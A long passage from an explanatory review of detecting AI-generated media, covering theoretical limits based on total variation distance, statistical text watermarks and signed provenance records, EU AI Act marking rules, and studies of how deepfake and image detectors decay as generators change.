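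A shop can put itself in the same position if it learns only from the fakes it catches. Suppose it receives 100 fake photos a month from an old generator and 100 from a new one. Its detector flags 90 from the old generator and 2 from the new one, and staff add the confirmed fakes to the training data. Only about 2% of the added examples come from the new generator, although it made half of the fakes. If the detector caught none of the new generator's images, the shop would add no examples of them, and retraining would not help however often the shop did it. The shop might also conclude from the low number of flags that fraud was rare.

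The shop can avoid this by making its own fakes with the new generator or by checking a random sample of photos. If 1% of photos are fake, a random sample of 100 will include one fake on average, even if the detector misses them all. This is a weak signal, and it helps only if the staff can recognise a fake without the detector.

One of Cartlidge's experiments suggests how much a weak signal helps. Hosts that played random parasites, which did not evolve, reached about 60 ones, compared with 50 for hosts left to drift. Hosts in a race that stayed engaged reached about 90.

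Developers can also lose the information they need to improve their detectors when those detectors are winning. If ten versions of a detector all catch every fake in a test set, developers can't tell from the results which version is best, even though some may do much better on the next generator. A harder test set would produce different scores for them.

Even when a deployed detector stalls, its weights stay the same until someone retrains it, so its recall falls only if the fakes change. By contrast, the hosts in the counting game degenerated, losing half their ones, because mutation kept changing them.

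## Can fakes become impossible to detect?

A detector that a new generator has defeated can recover only if the new fakes still differ from genuine items. The size of that difference limits every detector, however well its developers train it. Total variation distance (TV) is a standard measure of the difference. For any set of possible items, there is a gap between the share of fakes that fall in the set and the share of genuine items that do, and TV is the largest such gap. It is 0 if fakes and genuine items follow the same distribution, and 1 if no item could come from both sources.

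Suppose there were only four kinds of photo:

| Kind of photo | Share of genuine photos | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% |
| B | 30% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 15% |

Kinds C and D together make up 40% of fakes and 30% of genuine photos. No other set of kinds has a wider gap, so the total variation distance (TV) between fakes and genuine photos is 0.1.

A detector also picks out a set, namely the items it flags, and the gap for that set is its recall minus its false-positive rate. For every possible detector, then,

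recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV.

With equal numbers of fakes and genuine items, accuracy is the average of the recall and the share of genuine items that the detector leaves alone:

accuracy = ½ × recall + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate) ≤ ½ + TV/2.

In the example, the best detector flags kinds C and D and is right 55% of the time. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, finds the same limit by adding up the unavoidable mistakes. For each kind of photo, the best detector picks the more likely source and is wrong whenever the photo came from the other source. The smaller shares in the table add up to 35 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 90%, and half of that, 45%, is the lowest possible error rate. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) gives the same formula for digital video.

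### The ceiling for a single item

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit on AUC. If you plot a detector's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold, the AUC is the area under the curve. Since recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the TV, the curve can never enter a triangle in the top left corner whose two short sides have length 1 − TV. Subtracting that triangle from the whole square gives

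AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest accuracy with equal numbers | Highest AUC | Highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, even the best possible detector misses at least 89% of fakes if it wrongly flags no more than 1% of genuine items. Catching 90% of fakes within that 1% limit requires a TV of at least 0.89.

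How close a detector can get to these ceilings depends on how the fakes differ from genuine photos. If one fake in ten has a flaw that no genuine photo has, and the other nine are perfect, a detector can catch that tenth with no false alarms. The four-kind example has the same TV, 0.1, but even kind D is only 1.5 times as common among fakes as among genuine photos, so the best possible recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is 1.5%.

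TV depends on how much fakes and genuine items overlap, not on how closely they resemble each other. If every genuine item is the number 0 and every fake is 0.01, the two are very similar but never overlap, so the TV is 1 and a detector can be perfect. Rounding both to one decimal place makes them identical, and the TV drops to 0. Processing that treats fakes and genuine items alike, such as compression, can lower the TV but never raise it. This helps explain why the detectors that Gushchin and colleagues retrained did worse on compressed and resized images.

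The argument that detection will get harder depends on better generators having a lower TV. To test this, Sadasivan and colleagues first trained small networks on artificial sequences from a known distribution, so that they could calculate the TV exactly. It fell as the networks grew. They then compared human text with the output of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Because there are too many possible texts to compare directly, they sorted the model's tokens (words or parts of words) into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The TV between these sequences was also lower for larger models. But the grouping discards most of what a text contains and can hide differences, so the true TV could be much higher.

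Newer models still have recognisable habits. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, mentions that AI models overuse the word "quietly". A generator that closely matched human writing would have no such habits.

Human writing also has no single distribution for a generator to match. Schnell notes that a schoolchild in an exam and a mathematician proving a lemma write very differently, and that AI text varies with the model and the prompt. A detector may therefore be able to separate AI text easily from one person's writing but hardly at all from another's. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), the main theoretical results do not address this problem because they assume one known human distribution.

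### Many samples from one source

The ceiling applies to whatever the detector examines at one time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector can often examine more than one item at a time. Unless fakes and genuine items follow identical distributions, enough independent items from one source will show whether that source produces fakes or genuine items.

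Suppose a social media account posts either only fakes or only genuine photos, in the proportions of the four-kind example. A detector can count the photos of kinds C and D and flag the account if their share is closer to 40% than to 30%. With equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, it would do about this well:

| Photos from the account | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 70% |
| 100 | 85% |
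| 400 | 98% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall would rise from 1.5% with one photo to about 97% with 400.

The number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/TV². If a better generator halves the distance, the detector needs about four times as many items. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds whatever form the difference takes. With n independent items, the TV between the two collections is at least

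1 − 2e^(−n × TV²/2).

For a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 and 1,000 items, this lower bound is 0.987, which is enough for an accuracy above 99%. If half of what a bot posts is indistinguishable from human work, a detector needs 4,000 items for the same guarantee.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested real detectors on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. AUC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages grew longer. In another test, a simple detector scored 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. In theory, if scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

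An account with a long history provides a large collection to examine, but a shop that receives one refund photo has only that photo. A fraudster who sends in many claims gives the shop more evidence, provided it can tell that they come from the same person.

The sentences of an essay and the frames of a video are also samples, but they depend on one another. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples and found that a detector needs more of them than it would if they were independent. In the extreme case, 400 copies of one photo are no more useful than a single copy. Schnell likewise notes that extra text cannot make the best possible detector worse but may not make it much better.

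The two results are compatible. As long as some difference remains between real and fake content, a detector needs more evidence as generators improve, and whether it can get enough depends on the setting.

### Detectors in an "unwinnable" race

In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) expect image detectors to lose eventually. They prove that against a perfect generator, whose images have the same distribution as real ones (a TV of 0), no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. If 70% of the images are real, a detector can be right at most 70% of the time.

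Their experiments used imperfect generators. They took 19 image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to food photos and anime faces, and converted all the images to 32 × 32 pixels. For each collection, they trained a diffusion model of the same design and six detectors to tell its output from the real images. Four of the detectors were small networks, two using the image's pixels as input and two using its frequencies. The other two started from ResNet-18, a larger network already trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers trained only the last layer of one and fine-tuned all of the other.

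They measured each collection's complexity by how poorly it compressed. The six detectors' average accuracy was 76–82% on the four simplest collections, 95–99% on the next five, and 80–94% on the ten most complex. Aczel and colleagues explain that the generator learned the simplest images almost perfectly, while the variety of the most complex ones hid its mistakes. Collections of medium complexity were hard enough to learn that the generator made mistakes, but regular enough that those mistakes were noticeable.

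But the variety made those mistakes harder to find mainly for weak detectors. On the food photos, the smallest network was right only 57.7% of the time when it worked from pixels, while the fine-tuned ResNet was right 99.9% of the time. The ResNet scored above 99% on 14 of the 19 collections, and its worst result was 93.8%, on handwritten Japanese characters.

A detector's accuracy also sets a minimum distance between the two distributions. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the earlier formula gives TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 99.9% implies a TV of at least 0.998, and even the worst result implies at least about 0.88, so these generators were far from the perfect one in the proof.

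Higher resolution helped the detectors further, because more pixels give a generator more fine detail to get wrong. Aczel and colleagues trained generators on one collection of medical scans at 32, 64 and 128 pixels across. At 128, all six detectors were very accurate, and the generated scans fell further short of the real ones on a standard measure of image quality.

The detectors had an easy task in some ways. Each one trained on the output of the generator it would face, and nobody had compressed or edited the images afterwards. The generators were also small by commercial standards. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that detectors will keep winning, but they cast some doubt on the claim that the contest is "unwinnable". An imperfect generator could still defeat detectors, because the highest possible accuracy falls steadily towards 50% as the TV approaches zero. The proof leaves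 open whether generators will get that close, which is an empirical question.

### Marking fakes on purpose

Even if a generator's ordinary output became indistinguishable from genuine material, its developer could add a watermark to make it detectable. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be high, so their bound allows nearly perfect detection.

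A language model writes one token at a time and usually has several suitable candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather. Normally it picks one at random. With a statistical watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few words before it. The text looks ordinary to readers, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key. According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and it changes only the source of the randomness.

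An older scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the arithmetic easier. At each step, the key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model favours green tokens. Suppose each list contains half the tokens and the model picks a green one 70% of the time. People who write without the key will hit green about half the time, whatever their style. A detector that counts green tokens can then keep false alarms below one in a million texts:

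| Length of text in tokens | Green tokens needed for a flag | Share of watermarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 2% |
| 200 | 134 | 84% |
| 400 | 248 | Over 99.9% |

The operator can calculate the false-positive rate in advance, even for unfamiliar kinds of writing, because the rate depends on the random key. The calculation assumes that a text contains little repetition, since repeated phrases give the same result each time.

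Watermarking also requires that the model can choose between different outputs. A model asked for 2 + 2 should always answer 4, which leaves no room for a pattern. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (2026) analyses the lowest possible share of watermarked texts that a detector will miss. Let α be the highest acceptable false-positive rate for any text. A person without the key might write exactly the same text as the model, so the detector may flag a given text under at most a share α of the possible keys. If the model writes text x with a probability Q(x) greater than α, the detector must miss copies of x that make up at least Q(x) − α of the model's output. The minimum miss rate is the sum of these amounts over all such texts.

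If the answer is always 4 and the false-positive limit α is 1%, the detector must miss at least 99% of the model's answers. No exact wording of a long essay is nearly that likely, so the minimum miss rate for the essay is zero. A developer can lower the miss rate by distorting the output, but changing the model's distribution by a total variation distance of d lowers it by at most d. To get from 99% to 89%, the model would have to answer something other than 4 at least 10% of the time. Computer code and lightly proofread text carry little of Claude's watermark because the model has few choices of wording.

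### Signed records

A provenance record is a note in a file's metadata about where the file came from. Under C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use, the software that creates a file computes a short code from the file's contents, signs the code with a private key, and adds the signature to the note. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the file or the note, the check fails, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

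False matches are therefore practically impossible as long as the private key stays secret. But the record is stored in the picture's metadata, so it is lost if a website discards the metadata, even though the picture looks the same. A watermark can survive that because it is part of the content itself, so the two methods complement each other.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure is the limit. Marks must be as reliable as is technically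 feasible, and tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, lists signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks as the code's two main techniques. Providers may also keep fingerprints or logs of their systems' output, so that someone can later check a suspicious item against them. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, adds that signatories must preserve existing marks where feasible and forbid users from removing them. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens for text, about 150 words. One of the code's co-chairs said that watermarking shorter text could reduce its quality.

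The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* reports that Google DeepMind has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, before the law required it. Anthropic decided to mark the output of its new models worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the marks to Europe.

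### What marks miss

Marks identify only the output of generators that use them. Suppose 40% of the fake photos a shop receives come from such generators, and 95% of those still carry a readable mark when they arrive. Checking for marks can then catch at most 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% of the fakes. If fraudsters switch to generators that don't add marks, that share falls, even though the marks work as well as before. Sadasivan and colleagues warned in 2023 that watermarks could prevent misuse only if all the major language models had them.

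Watermarks can also disappear. Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Sadasivan and colleagues removed an earlier kind of watermark from most passages with only a slight loss of quality. They also showed that people could write text that a detector wrongly flagged as watermarked. The guaranteed false-positive rate therefore applies to ordinary writing, but not to text that deliberately imitates the watermark.

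A watermark does not show that anyone meant to deceive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could get a watermark if Claude tidied it up. An honest buyer might also use an AI tool to brighten a photo of a toy that is broken. A shop that rejected every watermarked photo would turn that buyer away.

The people who receive a fake may not be able to check it, either. Reading a text watermark requires the provider's key or a service that uses it. In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer such a service. In October, Ball (2026) complained in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people had no access to the detectors that read these marks.

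A missing mark is weak evidence that a photo is fake while most genuine photos are unmarked too. Cameras that sign their photos could change this. Like a prinia's egg signature, a camera signature is a hard-to-forge mark on the genuine item. But signatures have to be common to be useful. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 photos, of which 100 are fake, and accepts any photo with a valid camera signature. If 5% of the genuine photos are signed, the share of fakes among the unsigned photos rises only from 1% to 1.05%. If 90% are signed, it rises to about 9%, and the shop has only 1,090 photos left to examine.

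## How quickly do image and video detectors go out of date?

Most photos and videos still carry no readable mark, so checking them requires a detector that looks for traces of generation. Those traces can disappear within a few years. In 2018, people in deepfakes (videos in which AI has swapped or altered a face) seldom blinked naturally, and *In Ictu Oculi* (2018) proposed using this flaw to detect them. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues note in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) that more advanced generators have since largely overcome the problem.

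### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In December 2019, Facebook and its partners opened a public contest for deepfake detectors. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. They trained their models on more than 100,000 short clips of paid actors, most with swapped faces, and followed their progress on a public leaderboard based on another 4,000 clips. The organisers then ranked the entries on 10,000 hidden clips.

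The best accuracy was 82.56% on the public test and 65.18% on the hidden test, where guessing would have scored 50%. The winner had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th.

Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, scored entries separately on two halves of the hidden clips, one showing actors from the same project and the other taken from the internet. The best entries still did very well on the actors, but the highest AUC on the internet clips was 0.734.

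The detectors' confidence was an even bigger problem than their ranking. The contest scored entries by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and rating every clip 50% likely to be fake would score 0.693. On the internet clips, the winner scored 0.661 and the third-placed team 0.704, so their probabilities were about as useful as a constant 50%.

The gap between the two tests does not measure how quickly detectors go out of date, because the internet clips were not necessarily newer than the training clips. Participants had also spent months adjusting their models to the leaderboard, which may explain some of the changes in ranking. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest with stricter rules. The organisers released the test set 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one submission per team, and the ranking changed little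 on a second, hidden test.

### Fakes that people met in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected media that people had found suspicious. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later anyone, could submit a file or link for checking. The dataset also includes posts that X users had flagged. It contains 45 hours of video and 1,975 images, all with realistic faces, and 56.5 hours of audio. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources and looking for signs such as lips that did not match the speech. Items they could not settle were dropped.

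Chandra and colleagues then tested published detectors without retraining them. They report that AUC was 50% lower than on the detectors' original test sets for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. The individual video scores they list imply a smaller drop, about 41%. Either drop would take a detector with an AUC near 1 close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

| AUC | Original test sets | 2024 media, detector unchanged | 2024 media, after retraining on part of it | Best commercial detector |
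|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three video detectors | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Three image detectors | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

The commercial detectors were the latest versions available in December 2024, and their makers had not seen the test data. Of the images that the best commercial image detector flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. For video, the best commercial detector was slightly more accurate than the best retrained open one (78% against 75%), although its AUC was slightly lower. The researchers suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from how they select their training data.

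None of the commercial detectors reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues give as a minimum for human forensic analysts. That figure comes from a review of the labels, not a test of analysts. The team leader checked a sample and disagreed with fewer than 10% of the labels, which the researchers took as a sign that 90% was achievable. But the leader and the labellers could have made the same mistakes. The labellers could also search for the original source, whereas a detector had only the file.

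It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to age, because the new material differed from the old in many ways. Newer generators clearly contributed. Two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on the others, and retraining cut this gap to 5%. But detectors also did badly when only some of the faces in a video were fake, or when someone had altered an object and left the faces alone. People could have made such fakes years earlier. The set also contained an unusually large share of difficult items, since users often submitted media that they could not judge themselves.

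### Old detectors on new fakes, and the reverse

Richings and colleagues kept more of these things constant. They used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos of people talking and gesturing. The first version appeared in August 2024 and the second dates from April 2025, though the researchers estimated that the techniques were about six months apart. The two versions show different people, and no fake in one was made with exactly the same tool as a fake in the other.

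They trained the same kind of detector on each version and tested both detectors on both, which makes a small time-shift test:

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall on fakes | Genuine videos wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 98.7% | 2.7% | 0.997 |
| Older | Newer | 64.2% | 4.2% | 0.902 |
| Newer | Older | 97.8% | 24.2% | 0.945 |
| Newer | Newer | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.998 |

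The detector trained on older fakes missed about 1 in 80 of those older fakes but more than 1 in 3 of the newer ones. Its AUC fell much less, from 0.997 to 0.902, which could suggest that the detector still ranked the new fakes correctly and that only its threshold was wrong.

That explains only a small part of the loss. An AUC of 0.902 means that the detector rates a genuine video as more likely to be fake than an actual fake in 9.8% of random pairs, up from 0.3%. If the scores for genuine and fake videos follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC should catch about 54% of fakes at a false-positive rate of 4.2%, and this one already did better, at 64.2%. A lower threshold could raise recall to roughly 82%, but the detector would then flag about 18% of genuine videos.

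The threshold matters more when the two cross-tests are compared. The newer detector caught nearly all the older fakes, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the genuine videos in that set, so part of its high recall came from flagging more videos overall, real or fake. Measured recall differs by 34 percentage points between the two cross-tests, but by the bell-curve estimate it would differ by only 15 to 20 points if the false-positive rates were equal.

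Escalation would produce a difference in this direction. But the newer detector did worse on the older fakes than on the new ones it had trained on, so it had not become better at everything. Two points in time are also too few to rule out a cycle.

The newer version also introduced avatars, a new kind of fake that animates a single still picture. Avatars make up about half of the fakes in its test set, and the older version has none. If the older detector had caught all the other fakes and missed 70% of the avatars, its recall would still have been about 64%. The result may therefore reflect the arrival of a new technique more than six months of steady improvement in old ones.

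### How much new data a detector needs

Richings and colleagues also tried updating the older detector with 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the newer training data. They used only the part of the detector that examines single frames, which accounted for most of its performance. For comparison, they trained the same network on the same new data, starting from a model trained to recognise ordinary objects but not on any deepfakes.

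With videos of only a few dozen people, updating the old detector worked better. With about 100 people or more, training a new one from scratch worked better and gave the best results overall. Each person appears in dozens of videos, so 100 people means thousands of clips. An operator without access to the generator could need a long time to collect that many from the internet.

Training on old fakes can therefore make a detector worse at catching new ones. When the researchers used half of the new data, the detector first trained on ordinary objects scored 81.2% on avatars, while the one first trained on old deepfakes scored 61.7%. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right. The loss was much smaller for the other kinds of fake. Richings and colleagues suggest that the detector first trained on deepfakes had specialised in traces that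 avatars do not contain.

With enough new data, though, a fairly simple detector recovered completely. The detector trained on the newer version had an AUC of 0.998 on new fakes, so they still differed clearly from genuine videos.

### Does every generator leave its own imprint?

Fontana, Diko and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025). They simulated the years from 2018 to 2025 by making six public datasets available to a detector in order of release. In each of 80 simulated months, the detector trained on a few hundred examples, mostly from recent datasets. At intervals, they tested it on all the datasets released so far and all those still to come.

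The experiments covered 618 configurations, using four small networks and eight ways of updating them. Many of the update methods preserved the networks' old abilities well. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.915 on datasets already released, but 0.528 on future datasets. Across all combinations of method and network, average AUC on future datasets ranged from 0.47 to 0.57.

From this they propose the Non-Universal Deepfake Distribution Hypothesis. It holds that each generator leaves a unique imprint that is of no use for recognising the next, so a detector that stops training cannot keep up. They also estimate how fast the remaining ability fades. On the next dataset, the best result in any configuration was 0.094 above guessing, and on average about 54% of such a margin was left one dataset later. After k further steps, that gives an AUC of

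0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54^k,

which is 0.515 for k = 3.

The experiment is a weak test of the hypothesis, because the datasets differ in much more than their generators. The first contains 620 small face-swap videos, and the later ones include 1.2 million images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The subjects, image sizes and genuine items change from one dataset to the next, along with the fakes.

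The last step in the sequence introduces no new generator. The fifth dataset contains images from versions 1.4 and 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, and the sixth contains images from version 1.4. If detectors had learned the generator's imprint, they should have done well on the sixth dataset, but no configuration scored above 0.594 on the next dataset at any step, including this one. Differences between the datasets other than the generator must have caused at least some of the failure.

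The networks were also small enough to run on a phone and were trained on at most 64,000 examples, compared with 5.8 million for full retraining. Larger detectors with more varied training may learn something more general. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites evidence that they can from an earlier project, Community Forensics, which collected images from thousands of generators. It found that detectors coped better with unfamiliar generators as the number and variety in training grew. This improvement would not happen if every generator's imprint were unique.

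### Gradual decay

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) gives a direct counterexample. It introduces a detector called FOX and compares it with four others trained on the same images, using 33 generators. Fourteen of these appeared after December 2024, including Midjourney v7, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. The scores for the older 19 follow from the published averages:

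| Detector | AUC on 19 older generators | AUC on the 14 newest |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| RINE | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| B-Free | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 |

The changes range from none to a loss of about 0.10, and even the weakest detector does far better than chance. The detector that decayed least was also the worst on older images, so slow decay alone is not a strong reason to choose a detector. FOX's developers ran the comparison themselves. The cut-off date applies to the image collection they used to choose the final version of each detector, and the training data may have a different one.

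In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested three of the same detector designs, unchanged, and three general-purpose AI models that can judge images. The test images had all circulated on X. They used Community Notes, short corrections that users attach to misleading posts, to find 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025. They compared these with an equal number of genuine photos that users had posted with a false context.

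Recall fell for all six detectors. RINE caught 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025, an average loss of 7 percentage points every six months. B-Free's recall fell from 70.7% to 41.7%. Among the general-purpose models, recall fell from 82.2% to 62.2% for Google's Gemma 3 and from 61.1% to 45.7% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The share of genuine photos wrongly flagged as AI-generated stayed fairly stable.

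This decline was gradual but large. RINE wrongly flagged about 30% of the genuine photos, so by late 2025 it flagged AI images only slightly more often than real ones. The figures for all AI images on X could be worse, because this collection includes only those that somebody noticed. On the other hand, the researchers' automatic labels matched manual ones for only 91% of a sample of AI images, and any real photos mislabeled as AI would make recall look too low.

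A smooth decline on a social network can also hide abrupt failures, because people switch generators at different times. If a detector caught 75% of one generator's images and 35% of its successor's, its average recall would fall gradually from 75% to 35% as users switched. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) cites earlier work in which performance dropped significantly at major changes in generator design. Detectors may therefore decay slowly while developers refine an existing method and quickly when a new one spreads, which would fit both the results from X and the older DeepSpeak detector's trouble with avatars.

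### Are generators adapting to detectors?

Detector developers respond to generators, but coevolution also requires generator developers to respond to detectors. Much of the decay measured so far happened without that response. Researchers made the DeepSpeak fakes with existing tools, and nobody adjusted them to fool Richings and colleagues' detector. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, five detectors trained on art from earlier diffusion models all did substantially worse on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. That model was simply newer and had a different design, although the prompts also differed, which may account for some of the loss.

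On the images from X, specialised detectors lost more recall than general-purpose models. Recall fell by 35 percentage points for RINE and 29 for B-Free, compared with 20 for Gemma and 15 for Grok. Real deceivers are more likely to have adapted, so the gap could mean that posters had checked their pictures against specialised detectors. A simpler explanation is that specialised detectors rely heavily on fine traces in the pixels, which better generators tend to remove. General-purpose models can also detect that a scene is implausible, such as the pope holding a rainbow flag, and a sharper picture doesn't make the scene more plausible.

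The kind of error a detector makes also does not show whether fakes were designed to evade detection, because new fakes can lead detectors to miss more of them either way. *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports on a contest in which some teams made deepfakes and others built detectors. Most of the detectors missed fakes more often than they flagged genuine items. On X, the errors of unchanged detectors also shifted towards missed fakes as generators improved.

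The rewards developers use in training are better evidence. According to *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), earlier attempts to make images more realistic relied largely on human preferences. A generator trained this way learns to make images that people prefer, and it fools detectors only as a side effect. Even the disappearance of the blinking clue fits this account, because a face that never blinks also looks odd to viewers.

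RealGen is an exception, since Ye and colleagues used detectors' scores as part of the reward for their image generator. They wanted more realistic images, but the generator still adapted to detectors. Its images also did better than other models' against a detector that wasn't used in training. In research, then, generators and detectors have begun adapting to each other, though one project is little evidence of how companies train the generators that most people use.

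Users can create some of the same pressure by switching generators. A fraudster whose pictures keep getting flagged can try other generators until one works. If many did this, more of the fakes in circulation would come from generators that detectors miss, even if no developer had tried to evade detection. The studies of real posts do not record how people chose their tools, so they cannot show how common this is.

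Current evidence suggests that image and video detectors go out of date mostly because generators change for reasons other than evading detection. If it became common to train generators with rewards for fooling detectors, as RealGen does, detectors would probably go out of date faster than they have so far.

### What an expert can still do

Hany Farid studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, and helped create DeepSpeak. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports him as saying that deepfakes have become good enough to evade tools he built to spot them. That fits the measured decay, but it does not show that anyone designed the fakes to evade his tools.

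PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile from June, reports that the expert has also begun to fail his own tests of spotting fakes by eye. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. He is still confident in his full investigations. An investigator can take hours over one video and look into where it came from, and so may still identify a fake that looks perfect.

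In October, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. This is an expert's guess, not a measurement. Even if half of all images were fake, a badly outdated detector's flags would often be wrong. If it flagged 40% of fakes and 30% of genuine images, roughly RINE's level on X in late 2025, only 57% of the images it flagged would be fake.

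A careful investigation takes time, but Farid told his students that for a post on social media, "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over." Checks by other users are even slower. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, AI-generated images on X took a median of 11.7 hours to get their first Community Note, about two hours longer than genuine photos with false captions.

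## Can constant retraining keep a detector current?

An operator who cannot stop a detector from decaying can still replace it often. A simple model shows how much recall this would preserve. Let d be the recall that an unchanged detector loses each month, T the number of months between releases, and L the number of months a developer needs to collect new fakes, train on them and release the result. Each release is L months out of date on its first day and L + T months out of date on its last. Its average staleness is therefore L + T/2, which is also the average retraining lag for a generator that appears at a random moment. If R₀ is the recall on fakes as new as the training data, then

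average recall = R₀ − d × (L + T/2).

In the test by Richings and colleagues, recall started at 98.7% and fell by 34.5 points over about six months, or 5.75 points a month. At this rate, different schedules would give these results:

| Time between releases | Preparation time | Average staleness | Average recall | Recall just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 84% | 76% |
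| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 months | 90% | 87% |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1 month | 93% | 90% |
| 1 week | 1 month | 1.1 months | 92% | 92% |

A shop that receives 200 fake claims a day would miss about 31 of them on the three-month schedule, and about 14 with monthly releases and two weeks of preparation. Cutting a month from the preparation time helps twice as much as cutting a month from the interval between releases, because slow preparation makes a release more out of date for the whole time it is in use. A developer who releases every week but needs a month to prepare each version does slightly worse than one who releases monthly and needs two weeks.

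The model is based on the assumptions that recall falls in a straight line, the threshold stays fixed and every release restores recall in full. The rate of decay is also uncertain. The two video collections are dated eight months apart, and if eight months is the better figure for the period of decay, the three-month schedule would average 88% and the fastest monthly one 94%. Full recovery also depends on collecting enough fakes from new generators.

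### Retraining in order of release dates

Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) built *AI-GenBench*, a test that imitates regular retraining. They ordered 36 image generators by release date, from CycleGAN in March 2017 to two versions of FLUX in August 2024, and divided them into nine windows of four. They trained a detector on the first window and tested it on the second, then trained it on the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. At each step they also tested it on the generators it had already been trained on. Before testing, they altered every image, for example by compressing or resizing it, to imitate what happens to pictures online.

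The best of AI-GenBench's own detectors had an average AUC of 0.942 on the next window. This is hard to reconcile with Fontana and colleagues' view that one generator's traces don't help a detector recognise the next. AI-GenBench is probably an easier test than Fontana and colleagues' because its genuine photos come from the same four collections throughout.

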